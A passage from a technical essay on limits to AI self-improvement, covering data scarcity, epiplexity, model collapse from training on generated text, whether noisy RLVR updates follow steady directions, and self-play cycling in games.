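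Even a large error in the estimated stock of text would not much change the date when it runs out. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the computation used for this kind of training grows fourfold. If developers divide the extra computation evenly between model size and data, they need twice as much text every year. A stock ten times larger would then last little more than three years longer.

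The estimate covers only public text, and other material can partly make up for the shortage. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing computer code into the training text had the same effect as doubling the text, even on tests of natural language alone. Code evidently contains structure that also helps with prose.

The supply of new text is changing too. Programmers used to post over 200,000 new questions a month on the website Stack Overflow, but the number fell below 50,000 within two years of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, according to 爱范儿's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026). Many of them now ask an AI system instead. The Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on more than a third of the web pages published since ChatGPT appeared, according to The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026), an article on a blog that campaigns against AI's harms. A growing share of the text that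 looks new and human is therefore the output of earlier models.

### What a paraphrase can add

If human text runs short, developers can have a computer make more text from what they already have. A basic theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, seems to say that this is pointless. Let W be some fact about the world, X a text that depends on it, and Y anything that a computer produces from X alone. Then

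I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose a witness saw someone leave by one of two doors, each equally likely beforehand, and names the right door 90% of the time. The testimony carries about 0.53 bits of information about the door. Somebody who rewords it a thousand times produces a thousand statements, but a person who reads all of them still has only a 90% chance of choosing the right door.

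A paraphrase may contain information from the model that wrote it as well as from the original text, so X in the inequality has to include both the text and the model. A weaker model trained on a stronger model's paraphrases can therefore learn facts from the stronger model's training, but a model trained on its own paraphrases gets no facts about the world beyond those in the text and its earlier training.

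The same information can still be easier or harder to learn in a different form. Chai and Xiong split the same text into tokens differently on repeated passes, a mild change of form that helped only when there was a lot of repetition. Finzi and colleagues found a clearer effect with chess games from Lichess. They trained some models on records that gave the moves before the final position, and others on records that gave the position first. A model can work out the final position by following the moves, but predicting the moves from the final position is much harder. The models trained on the harder order had a higher loss but learned more about chess. After further training on two new tasks, they solved puzzles about as well as the other models and were much more accurate at judging which side had the better position.

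Both sets of records contained the same games, so an observer with unlimited computation would have learned the same things from either. A useful account of what makes data new therefore has to include the learner's limits.

### How games can teach more than their rules

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess and the training procedure can be written as a short computer program. According to classical information theory, its output contains hardly more information than the program itself, apart from the random choices made during training. Yet the trained network needed megabytes to store what it had learned.

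Finzi and colleagues resolve the puzzle by measuring information for a learner with limited computation. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to a dataset X within a time limit T. The best one, P*, minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first part is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average surprisal of the data under the program's probabilities. A longer program is worthwhile only if it reduces the surprisal by more than its own extra length. They then define two quantities:

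epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity is the amount of structure that the learner can extract from the data, and time-bounded entropy is the amount that still looks random to it. The best program for predicting a million coin flips is one line that gives each outcome a probability of one half, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the time-bounded entropy is a million bits. For a million alternating zeros and ones, both are close to zero. English text has a lot of both, because a program that predicts it well must contain grammar and facts but will still often get the next word wrong.

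Computation can increase either quantity. For example, a cryptographic random-number generator expands a short secret key into a long string of digits. Someone with unlimited time could try every key and would find no more information in the string than in the key, but to anyone else the string looks random. Finzi and colleagues prove that the string's time-bounded entropy is almost as large as its length, while its epiplexity is almost zero.

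The researchers used cellular automata to show that computation can also create structure. These are rows of black and white cells in which a cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours, so a table with eight entries gives the complete rule. The researchers ran three such rules for 48 steps each and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Although the rules were equally short and ran for the same number of steps, the models learned rule 15 almost immediately and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, whose patterns are complex but partly predictable, they kept improving as computation increased.

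Chess resembles rule 54. The rules determine the best move in every position in principle, but nobody can carry out the calculation. AlphaZero's games revealed some of the consequences of the rules, and its network stored them as shortcuts. This does not contradict the data processing inequality, which concerns information about an outside source and doesn't account for how much computation is needed. Self-play cannot reveal who won the world championship in 1972, because the rules don't determine it.

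Data can teach a learner something that the process that generated the data never used. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A mystery writer may choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to reason from the clues. Finzi and colleagues tested this idea with sequences of eight symbols, generated from a table of probabilities for what follows each symbol. Models shown only part of the table learned to estimate the rest from the sequence, which the generating program had never done.

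However, a learner with enough computation can exhaust what there is to learn from a short program. In another experiment with rule 54, the epiplexity rose with the learner's computation up to a threshold and then dropped abruptly, probably because the model could now apply the rule step by step and no longer needed the shortcuts. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) argues similarly that a model without a market simulator's code can learn from the simulated markets, but that their epiplexity can collapse for a model that has the code. Self-generated games also stop being new once the learner has absorbed the strategies they reveal, which happens quickly in noughts and crosses and very slowly in chess.

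### Estimating structure from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. In the simpler of their two methods, they record the model's loss on each piece of data just before it trains on that piece, subtract the finished model's loss on the same piece, and add up the differences:

epiplexity ≈ sum of (loss at first sight − loss of the finished model)

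On a graph, the amount of structure a model learns is the area between its loss curve and the curve's final level. Suppose a model trains on a million tokens, and its loss falls in a straight line from 10 bits to 4 over the first 200,000 tokens, then stays at 4. The area is a triangle of ½ × 6 × 200,000 = 600,000 bits, or 75 kilobytes of structure. The remaining 4 bits per token are time-bounded entropy, which comes to 4 million bits for another million tokens from the same source. The area is zero for coin flips, because the curve never falls, and small for very simple data, because the curve falls at once. The team repeats the calculation with different model sizes and training lengths, and for each amount of computation keeps the combination with the smallest sum of structure and entropy.

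The subtraction is a shortcut without a strict justification. A more rigorous method trains a second model on text sampled from the first and counts the bits needed to guide the second model towards the first. This takes 2 to 10 times as long as the subtraction. The subtraction usually gives estimates several times larger, but the two methods ranked datasets in much the same order.

The team used the rigorous method to compare web text, chess games and small photographs. The text contained the most structure and the photographs the least, although the photographs contained the most information overall. More than 99% of that information was unpredictable detail in the pixels. The greater structure in text may help explain why training on it gives models such a wide range of abilities.

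The simple method can also estimate structure from a scaling law. If the part of the loss caused by limited data falls as 1/D^b, where D is the amount of data, the extractable structure grows as D^(1−b), given enough computation. With Hoffmann's published exponent of 0.28, ten times as much text contains about 5.2 times as much structure. The other published constants imply that Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens contain about 16 gigabytes of structure, roughly 3% of the information in the text. The true figure is probably lower, because this method tends to give high estimates. The calculation assumes that the new text comes from the same source as the old, so it gives no reason to expect the same growth from text that a model writes for itself.

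Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner extracts, but not whether that structure is correct or useful for a particular task, both of which matter for self-improvement. For example, a calculator that never carries would produce sums with a perfectly learnable pattern, and a model trained on them would learn to add wrongly.

The usual estimate starts from an untrained network, but self-improvement requires an estimate of what a dataset would add to what the system has already learned. The definition can cover this case if the program has access to the existing model, but Finzi and colleagues did not focus on it. The simple estimate is also unreliable for repeated text, where a low loss may only reflect memorisation. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither method gives a per-batch signal that takes little compute and that a system could train on directly.

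Some evidence supports using epiplexity to choose data. Finzi and colleagues re-examined an earlier experiment with a method that favours whichever kinds of text the model is currently learning fastest. The method had improved results on outside tests, and they found that it had chosen text with higher epiplexity. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses the measure to generate training data as well as to select it.

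### What happens when a model learns from its own output

A model's unselected output is the least promising source of new data so far, because repeated training on it can erase what the model had learned. Researchers call this model collapse, and a normal distribution (a bell curve) is enough to show how it works.

A program starts with a bell curve whose variance, a measure of its width, is 1. In each round, it draws 100 numbers from the current curve, calculates their mean and variance, and uses these for the next curve. The 100 numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the calculated variance is on average 99% of the previous variance. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37% of the original.

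A few runs with unusually high variance pull that average up. A typical run keeps only about 13% of the original variance, and the centre of its curve typically moves by 0.8 of the original standard deviation. The standard correction, which divides by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance, keeps the expected variance at its original value. A typical run still ends with only about 36% of that value, because random errors accumulate and nothing pulls the curve back to where it began.

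Rare cases disappear in a similar way. If one text in a hundred describes an unusual event, a sample of 100 texts has a 37% chance of containing no such text. A model that reproduces the frequencies in a sample with none will never write about the event, and neither will its successors.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, observed this in language models. They trained a model of 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process for several generations. The later models did worse on real text and increasingly produced strange passages that the original model would hardly ever have written. When the team kept a random 10% of the original articles in each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly.

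Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers keep their old data when they generate more. They tested both replacing the data in each round and adding each round's output to all the earlier data. In a simple statistical model, the error kept growing with replacement but stayed below a fixed limit with accumulation. They found the same contrast in experiments with language models trained on short children's stories.

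The bell curve shows why both remedies work. If the calculation in each round uses every number drawn so far, including the first 100 from the true curve, the expected loss of variance is 1% in the first round, 0.25% in the second and about 0.11% in the third. The total expected loss levels off at about 1.6%. Fresh data instead pulls the curve back towards the original in every round.

| Numbers used in each round | Expected variance after 100 rounds |
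|---|---|
| 100 from the latest curve | 37% |
| 90 from the latest curve and 10 from the original | 95% |
| All numbers drawn so far, with 100 more each round | 98% |

Both remedies prevent decline, but neither makes the curve more accurate than the original data would allow, and the argument for steady improvement depends on accuracy rising. Accumulation also takes more computation as the rounds continue, and by round 100 each calculation uses 10,000 numbers.

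Selecting a model's outputs with a verifier can raise its accuracy. Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and a tenth of the wrong ones. About 94% of the accepted answers are then correct. If the next model reproduces that share, a second round raises it to more than 99%. Now suppose that a quarter of the wrong answers contain a mistake that the verifier never detects. These make up 10% of all answers at first, and repeated selection keeps them while removing the other wrong answers, so the share of correct answers approaches 60/70, or about 86%. Even when selection reduces errors, it can leave the model with less variety, because a verifier doesn't bring back a rare correct method once it has dropped out of the sample.

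### The dispute in 2026

People still disagree about how much model collapse matters in practice. The AI Downside treats Pew's figure as a sign that future models may get quietly worse. But people choose which web pages to publish and often edit them, so pages with signs of AI authorship differ from the raw output in Shumailov's experiment. The older human text also still exists, so the web resembles the experiment with accumulated data more closely than the one with replacement. Pew's finding does suggest that fresh human text will be harder to find, which matters because even a small share of it greatly helps prevent collapse.

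Some results suggest that generated text can be valuable. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) contrasts the rule of thumb that web text is worth training on for about four epochs with a report that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, kept improving for up to 12 epochs on synthetic text. Kim and colleagues trained a model on the output of another of the same size and design, and the new model had a lower loss. This is compatible with the limit that Zenil and colleagues found for self-imitation, because the copy is never perfect and here the differences helped. However, the result from Kim and colleagues covers only one round.

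Generated data that has passed a check already works fairly well in mathematics and programming, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects that a system with a good enough learning algorithm could learn most of what it needs in digital environments. He expects it would then need only a little human data to check that its skills carry over.

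Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, replies that much of the necessary data does not exist yet. It is in the heads of experienced engineers or depends on experiments that nobody has done, and collecting it would take months or years. The data processing inequality supports Reed on this point. A system can compute the consequences of what it already has, but it can't compute the result of an experiment unless existing knowledge determines that result.

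To count as new, a source must supply structure that the learner lacks, can learn with the computation it has, and can distinguish from error. The first two conditions depend on the learner as well as the source, so a source can stop being new without changing. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) accordingly argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that a self-improving system has to keep producing tasks that are neither too simple nor too hard for its current ability. The third condition is harder for a system to meet by itself, because its mistakes can be as regular as its knowledge. Lower loss on its own output can't show which of the two it is learning, so it needs outside feedback to tell them apart.

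## Whether training updates move in a steady direction

In the earlier example of noisy training, the useful part of each step is a tenth the size of the random part. A single step therefore points 84 degrees away from the useful direction, and two successive steps look almost unrelated. Over many steps, the useful parts add directly, while the independent random parts partly cancel. Their squared lengths add, so the total random distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The useful and random totals are equal after 100 steps, and after 10,000 the model's overall displacement is within 6 degrees of the useful direction.

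This calculation assumes that the noise is independent from step to step. If each random push lasted for 100 steps, the useful movement would need 10,000 steps to catch up with the noise instead of 100. An error that always points the same way never cancels. For example, a checker that always accepts the same kind of wrong answer pushes the model towards that mistake at every step, and the push accumulates as fast as the useful movement does.

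The useful direction must also stay constant. Suppose the useful part of each step moves the model one unit. If the direction of that part changed at random every 1,000 steps, the useful parts would move the model about 10,000 units from its starting point after 100,000 steps, instead of 100,000 units. Each 1,000-step stretch might still lower the loss, but its direction would not help predict the next one.

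### Steep and flat directions

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at one point, and the Hessian describes how that slope changes nearby. The Hessian is a table with one row and one column for each parameter. The entry in row 3 and column 7, for instance, is the rate at which the slope along parameter 3 changes as parameter 7 increases. Software can use this table to calculate a set of perpendicular directions in parameter space, each with its own curvature. The loss rises quickly on both sides in high-curvature directions, called steep here, while the slope hardly changes over a long distance in low-curvature directions, called flat.

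Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, studied networks that sort images into ten classes. These networks have many thousands of parameters but only about ten steep directions, one for each class. The steep directions contained little of the gradient early in training but soon contained nearly all of it. After that, the set of steep directions changed little over long periods.

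Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning might happen mostly within these few directions. For a small enough step, the loss falls by the step size times the squared length of the gradient, so the part of the gradient in the steep directions should account for nearly all the progress. They noted that this holds only if the slope stays roughly constant during the step. Another reason for caution is that the gradient also seemed to align closely with the steep directions when they trained networks on images with random labels, where there was nothing general to learn. An indirect measure of this alignment was 0.86, compared with 0.96 for a similar network with correct labels.

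Song and colleagues tested the suggestion in 2024. They trained networks normally for a while, then split each gradient into the part along the steep directions and the rest, and continued training with only one of the two. Updates in the steep directions soon stopped reducing the training loss. Updates in the remaining directions reduced it about as well as ordinary training did, although they used only a small part of the gradient.

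Zakarin and Singh (2025) repeated the test in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, using small networks and small image datasets, and varied when they made the switch. When they switched to steep-only steps after 30 ordinary steps, the loss kept falling until about step 50 and then stalled. Switching to flat-only steps led to a lower final training loss than ordinary training for most switching points.

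A loss with only two parameters shows how this can happen:

loss = 50x² − y

Suppose a valley has a curvature of 100 across and none along its length, where the floor drops by 1 for each unit of distance downstream. If the step size is 0.01 and each estimate of the slope across the valley has a random error of about 10, every step lands about 0.1 from the floor, on one side or the other. At that distance the true gradient is 10 across the valley and 1 along it, so the component across the valley makes up 99% of the gradient's squared length.

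Steps that use only the steep part bounce from wall to wall forever, and their loss averages 0.5 above the floor. Steps that use only the flat part lower the loss by 0.01 each, the same as the average for full steps. The small-step formula predicts that the steep part will lower the loss by 1 per step, but at a distance of 0.1 from the floor the loss is only 0.5 above its value there, so the steep part can't lower it by more than 0.5.

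Steep-only steps can even raise the loss. In this example, a step from any point less than 0.1 from the floor lands higher up on average. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for bowl-shaped losses with many parameters. If the steep directions are much more curved than the flat ones, steep-only steps within a certain range of sizes raise the expected loss, while flat-only steps of the same sizes lower it. The paper also shows that small steps reduce the steep part's share of the gradient, while larger ones increase it until it is close to the maximum. The proof assumes that steep directions make up a fixed share of all directions, whereas the image networks have only about ten, so it is more useful for explaining the mechanism than for predicting how a particular network will behave.

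The steep part of each step seems to keep the model out of regions where the loss curves too sharply for the step size. When Zakarin and Singh trained with only the flat part, training often became unstable at larger step sizes. The highest curvatures kept rising until the loss shot up, whereas in ordinary training they rose and then levelled off. The steep part may also improve accuracy on unseen images. When the researchers mixed the two parts in different proportions, a larger flat part gave a lower training loss, but the best test accuracy came from mixtures that gave relatively more weight to the steep part.

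At least one experimental result was irregular. With ten steep directions removed from the start, a small network reached about 54% accuracy on photographs, close to the 55% of ordinary training, but with only five removed, it reached just 35% to 38%.

### The river valley and the size of steps

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, proposed that a language model's loss is shaped like a river valley, with steep hillsides on either side of a gently descending river. The loss at any moment is the height of the river plus the model's height above it. Noise keeps the model bouncing between the hillsides while it drifts downstream, and lasting progress comes from the drift.

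They wanted to explain a puzzle about the learning rate, or step size. Developers commonly use a cosine schedule, which gradually shrinks the step size to a minimum at the planned end of the run. An alternative, warmup-stable-decay, keeps the step size large for most of the run and cuts it quickly near the end. During the long stable phase, the loss is higher than under the cosine schedule and falls slowly. When the step size is cut, the loss drops sharply and often ends up lower than the cosine schedule's.

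The two-parameter valley reproduces this pattern. The table shows the average result of 1,000 steps that start on the valley floor.

| Step size | Descent of the floor | Extra loss from bouncing | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | 10.00 | 0.50 | 9.50 |
| 0.001 throughout | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 for 980 steps, then 0.001 for 20 | 9.82 | 0.03 | 9.79 |

For about the first 50 steps, the small step size gives the lower loss because it causes less bouncing. After that, the large step size gives the lower loss, and briefly reducing it at the end removes most of the remaining extra loss. A flat stretch in a loss curve is therefore poor evidence that the updates aren't helping, because some progress may show only after the step size falls.

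Wen and colleagues looked for this valley shape in real language models by measuring the loss along a straight line between two saved versions. The loss dipped in the middle when both versions came from the stable phase, as if they sat on opposite sides of a valley. It fell smoothly from the earlier version to the later one when both came from the final phase. They suggest that the hillsides come from text with many plausible continuations, and the river from text with a nearly certain continuation, which often involves facts. A simplified language model that predicts each word from only the previous one showed the same pattern.

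The step-size schedule matters for a model that is supposed to keep learning. Unlike a constant step size, a cosine schedule needs a training length fixed in advance, and raising the step size again afterwards causes losses that take a lot of compute to recover. Wen and colleagues trained models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters with a schedule that cuts the step size briefly whenever someone needs a finished model, then returns to large steps. One run produced models at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens that were about as good as those from three separate cosine runs, each tuned for its own length. The new text did not differ much from the old, so the experiment does not show what happens when the subject matter changes.

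Wen and colleagues call the river valley a conjecture. Their proofs assume that it exists and that the river turns slowly, so they can't be used to show that training follows a steady direction. The proofs show that if such a river exists, heavy noise doesn't prevent progress along it.

Some further support comes from Muon, an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into steps) that developers have used to train large models such as Kimi K2. Muon rebalances each step so that a few strong components do not dominate it. *AMUSE* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2026) found that this reduces the share of the step that lies along steep directions, at least in networks small enough for the researchers to calculate those directions. Enlarging the flat part of Muon's steps made training faster, while enlarging the steep part could make it unstable. The researchers then modified Muon to calculate the gradient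 closer and closer to an average of the model's recent positions, where there is less bouncing. On a language model with 720 million parameters, ordinary Muon needed 1.51 times as many steps as the modified version to reach the same result. The valley picture led to a useful design, although the speed-up may have other explanations.

### One direction for each table of weights

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model using an automatic checker, is a harder test because its signal is noisier. The checker gives a single score to a whole answer, which may run to thousands of words. Training therefore discourages sensible steps if the final answer is wrong, and encourages mistakes if the model recovers from them and gets the answer right.

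Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, nevertheless found a very simple pattern. Most of a language model's parameters, or weights, are arranged in large tables called matrices. For each matrix, they subtracted the values before training from the values after it. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition splits such a table of changes into simple components, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row, and ranks them by size. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, the full change contains 16 million numbers, but its largest component needs only about 8,000. They added only the largest component for each matrix to the original model and tested the result.

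According to the abstract, rebuilding the model with only the largest component of each matrix's change recovered over 99% of the performance gains. The body of the paper supports a weaker claim. It reports relative accuracy, which is the rebuilt model's accuracy divided by the fully trained model's, and this averaged 99.17%. If training raises accuracy from 70% to 72%, a rebuilt model with a relative accuracy of 99% scores 71.3% and recovers only 64% of the gain. If training raises accuracy from 40% to 80%, the same relative accuracy means recovering 98% of the gain. Cai and colleagues also scaled each component up to the size of the whole change, so the result concerns the direction of the largest component and not its original size. Other large components also improved reasoning when used alone, though by less.

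The pattern seems fairly general. The abstract lists 8 models and 7 training algorithms, while the introduction lists 13 models and 10 algorithms, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters from several developers. Models trained to imitate worked solutions, without reinforcement learning, did not show the pattern, and their weights changed 10 to 100 times as much.

Cai and colleagues describe movement along the main direction as nearly linear. They report an average R², the share of variation that a straight-line fit explains, of 0.914. But their fit relates the main direction at each saved version of the model to that version's accuracy, not to time. Each direction has thousands of numbers, far more than a run has saved versions, so a good fit is easier to achieve than it seems.

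In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's weights change linearly during training by fitting a straight line to each weight's value against the training step. Over 70% of the weights had an R² above 0.7, and the typical R² was about 0.8. When the same model learned from worked solutions instead, the typical R² was about 0.4. They found strong linearity in all 13 of their RLVR settings, which covered Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and three algorithms (GRPO, REINFORCE++ and GSPO).

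If a weight moves at random with no drift, a straight line fitted to its path has an average R² of about 0.44, and only about a quarter of such random walks exceed 0.7. The RLVR result is clearly higher, but the steady drift can still be small. If a weight's path consists of steady drift and independent noise, an R² of 0.8 requires a total drift less than twice the net random movement. Over 1,000 steps, the drift in each step would then be only about a twentieth of the noise, so single steps would look almost aimless.

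The value of 0.4 for learning from worked solutions matches a random walk, but a smooth path that changes direction halfway could give the same value.

Wang and colleagues argue that noise in the training signal helps keep the path straight, because rare patterns get lost and only the most frequent successful ones accumulate. To test this, they added artificial noise to the training on worked solutions. The median R² rose from 0.43 to as much as 0.58, but fell when they added still more noise. They also ruled out the usual optimiser and earlier training on worked solutions as explanations, since the linearity survived when they switched to plain SGD and when they started from a model with no such training.

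Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report an even better fit in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*. They trained three Qwen models with GRPO for 500 steps each on MATH, a collection of competition problems. For each table of weights, they found the single direction that accounts for most of the movement over the run and plotted how far the weights had moved along it. A straight line fitted this plot with an R² above 0.98 for most tables.

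A high R² along the main direction of movement can't rule out random movement, because a random walk also produces one. In a random walk through a space with very many dimensions, one direction accounts for about 81% of the squared distance from the start, because the method chooses that direction after seeing the whole path. The position along it follows the first quarter of a sine wave, which a straight line fits with an R² of 0.96. Wei and colleagues give a breakdown for only one table of weights, where the main direction accounts for 81.4% of the movement in the five largest directions. The corresponding share for a random walk is about 84%.

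### Predicting a run from its first steps

A better test is to extend the line past the last training update and check whether the model improves. If the updates were a random walk, continuing in the same direction would not make the model better at mathematics.

Wei and colleagues fitted their lines to the first 75 or 100 steps of each run and used them to predict all the weights at step 500, without further training. Ordinary training raised the three models' scores on MATH from 48.2%, 64.0% and 73.9% to 71.5%, 85.5% and 88.5%. The predicted models scored 71.6%, 85.6% and 87.4%. On five other sets of mathematics problems, the predicted models' average scores were within two points of the trained models' scores, and higher for two of the three. The first fifth of each run, or less, therefore contained nearly all the information about the direction of the rest. This is strong evidence that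 updates add up to consistent movement despite their noise.

Predictions further ahead were much less reliable. All three models were worse at step 1,000 than at step 500, which contradicts the paper's abstract, where it mentions "continued improvement" when extrapolating from the first 50 steps to step 1,000.

| Model | Steps of real training | Predicted step 500 | Predicted step 750 | Predicted step 1,000 |
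|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50 | 70.8% | 70.8% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 125 | 70.9% | 71.7% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 50 | 84.1% | 82.5% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 125 | 83.7% | 73.8% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50 | 84.7% | 57.4% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 125 | 87.5% | 88.0% | 85.6% |

The largest model fell to 22.7%, far below its score before training. Observing more steps helped two of the models but made the long-range predictions for Qwen3-4B-Base worse. Wei and colleagues conclude that the best number of steps to observe must be found separately for each model. This makes the method less useful for forecasting, because finding that number requires testing the predicted models.

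Wang and colleagues saw the same rise and fall. When they extended a line from the first 300 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, peaked at around step 900 and then declined. They got better results by alternating between real training and extrapolation, so that the real steps could correct the direction. With 20 real steps for every 100 extrapolated ones, a model needed 180 real steps to reach an accuracy that otherwise took 1,100. These results are what we would expect if the direction of training updates changed slowly.

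### Updates that a straight line predicts badly

In *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) dispute the claim that updates are linear. They saved versions of four models at regular intervals during RLVR and took the largest component of each change in the weights. They then fitted straight lines to the first ten saved versions and used them to predict the next five. For more than half of the updates, the prediction's R² was below zero, meaning the line was less accurate than the average of the five true values.

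This result can be consistent with the R² values of 0.8 and above, because the two kinds of number measure different things. Wang and colleagues and Wei and colleagues each fitted a line to a path and measured how well it described that same path. Chen and colleagues measured how well a line predicted points that were not used to fit it, which is much harder. Suppose the next five values are 101, 102, 103, 104 and 105, and the line predicts 104, 105, 106, 107 and 108. The prediction has the right slope and is only about 3% too high, but its R² is −3.5 because the error is large compared with the variation among the five values. R² can also fall below zero when a weight moves steadily and then levels off.

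The finding shows that a straight line poorly predicts the exact values of many weights, even a short way ahead, but it does not show that over half of the updates lack a steady direction. The predictions on MATH could still succeed because a model may perform well even when many of its weights are slightly wrong.

Chen and colleagues also compared methods of speeding up training. With 250 steps each, two methods based on linear extrapolation did worse than ordinary training in six of eight comparisons, though often by little. Cai and colleagues, who developed one of the two, AlphaRL, had reported that it made training up to 2.5 times faster. Chen and colleagues' own method, a small network that learns to predict curved paths, slightly outperformed ordinary training on all four models, using 250 steps instead of 400. On the model with 7 billion parameters, it averaged 24.2% across five sets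 of problems, against 24.0% for ordinary training. An independent comparison would be valuable, since Chen and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method. Wei and colleagues also tried a network that predicts curved paths and found no consistent advantage over a straight line.

### How much of the objection survives

Noisy training steps can add up to progress in general. The loss can keep falling while steps point almost entirely across the valley in the loss surface rather than along it, and in RLVR the first 75 steps can be enough to predict a model that matches one trained for 500. The exception is noise that is not independent from step to step. More steps do not average out a consistent error in the data or the checker, and we cannot detect such an error by checking whether the path is straight, because a consistent error also produces a straight path.

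The claim that the training path wanders is partly true. The path does bend, so extrapolating along an old direction eventually makes a model worse. But this is less of a problem than it seems, because ordinary training recalculates the gradient at every step and can follow the bend.

However, each of these experiments followed a single training run on a fixed collection of data or problems, so they do not show whether updates keep a steady direction over repeated rounds of self-improvement. In sustained self-improvement, the system produces new data in every round, and the useful direction may change from one round to the next. Updates could follow a straight path within each round while later rounds undo the progress of earlier ones. Researchers could check this by comparing the direction of the total change in one round with that in the next, alongside the held-out score. In all of these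 experiments, people supplied the correct answers or the text, so the results also do not address the remaining form of the objection, that a system which judges its own output has no fixed objective.

### Steady movement and wider ability

Even a perfectly straight path would show only that the updates are consistent with one another, not that they improve the model. When Wang and colleagues made the step size ten times larger, training became less stable and accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped by roughly 30%, but the paths of the weights remained as straight as before, with an R² above 0.7.

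Their mathematical analysis also suggests what the steady direction represents. It assumes that the weights move so little that each one's effect on the output hardly changes. Under that assumption, the average GRPO update stays close to

√(p/(1 − p)) × v

where p is the share of answers that are correct and v is the average gradient of the original model's own successful answers. The first factor changes only from 0.5 to 2 as the success rate rises from 20% to 80%, and v does not change at all. The further the model moves from its starting point, the less exact this becomes. On this account, the direction is steady because training keeps making the model more likely to do what already worked before training began. That can raise accuracy a great deal, since a model that solves a problem once in five attempts may learn to solve it nearly every time. But v contains nothing from problems that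 the original model never solved, so a straight path may be a sign that training is strengthening existing abilities and adding few new ones.

The gains can also be narrow. In one ordinary RLVR run that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, accuracy rose from 31.7% at step 200 to 38.3% at step 1,200 on AIME 2024, but only from 27.1% to 28.6% on a set of programming problems.

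## Self-play in games and formal proof

In self-play, a program plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent changes whenever it learns. Programs that learn board games this way have some of the longest records of self-improvement, which suggests that updates can lead to progress without a fixed objective. Whether self-play works depends partly on the game.

### Two learners going in circles

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Ann wins a point from Bob if the coins match and loses one to him if they differ. Let y be Ann's probability of showing heads minus her probability of showing tails, and let x be the same for Bob. Ann's average gain per game is then xy, which she tries to raise and Bob tries to lower. The solution is x = y = 0, where each player shows heads or tails with equal probability and neither can gain by changing alone.

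Suppose both players learn by gradient steps of size 0.1, taken at the same time. The slope of xy is y in Bob's direction and x in Ann's, so

new x = x − 0.1y

new y = y + 0.1x

Squaring and adding these gives (new x)² + (new y)² = 1.01 × (x² + y²). Each step therefore takes the pair about 0.5% further from the solution, and 100 steps take it 64% further, since 1.01^50 ≈ 1.64. If Bob starts by showing heads 75% of the time and Ann half the time, Ann moves towards heads to match him. Bob then moves towards tails to avoid matching her, and Ann follows. After about 63 steps they have circled the solution once and are 37% further from it than at the start.

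This example has no noise, and each player's step is the right response to what the other is doing at that moment. Shorter steps don't solve the problem. With ten times as many steps, each a tenth as long, the pair still ends up 5% further away than it started, compared with 64% for the longer steps.

In ordinary training, small enough steps reduce a single quantity, the loss. No such quantity exists for Ann and Bob. With extremely small steps, they move round a circle and return to their starting positions, so a quantity that fell at every step would have to end up both lower than it started and unchanged. Each player follows their own slope, which the other player's moves keep changing.

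However, the average position over a lap is close to the solution. A player who used Ann's average strategy would show heads about half the time, and Bob could hardly exploit that. This is one reason to train a program against a mixture of past opponents instead of only the latest one.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the same problem without gradients. A program that always plays rock learns to beat itself by always playing paper. The next version plays scissors, and the one after that plays rock again. After 300 rounds of training, each version has beaten the one before it, but the program is back where it started. Its win rate against the previous version looks like progress, but testing it against a fixed and varied set of opponents would show that it hasn't improved.

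### Why many games still reward skill

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, gave this problem a general form. Let φ(v, w) measure how well player v does against player w. A game is transitive if every player has a rating f such that

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

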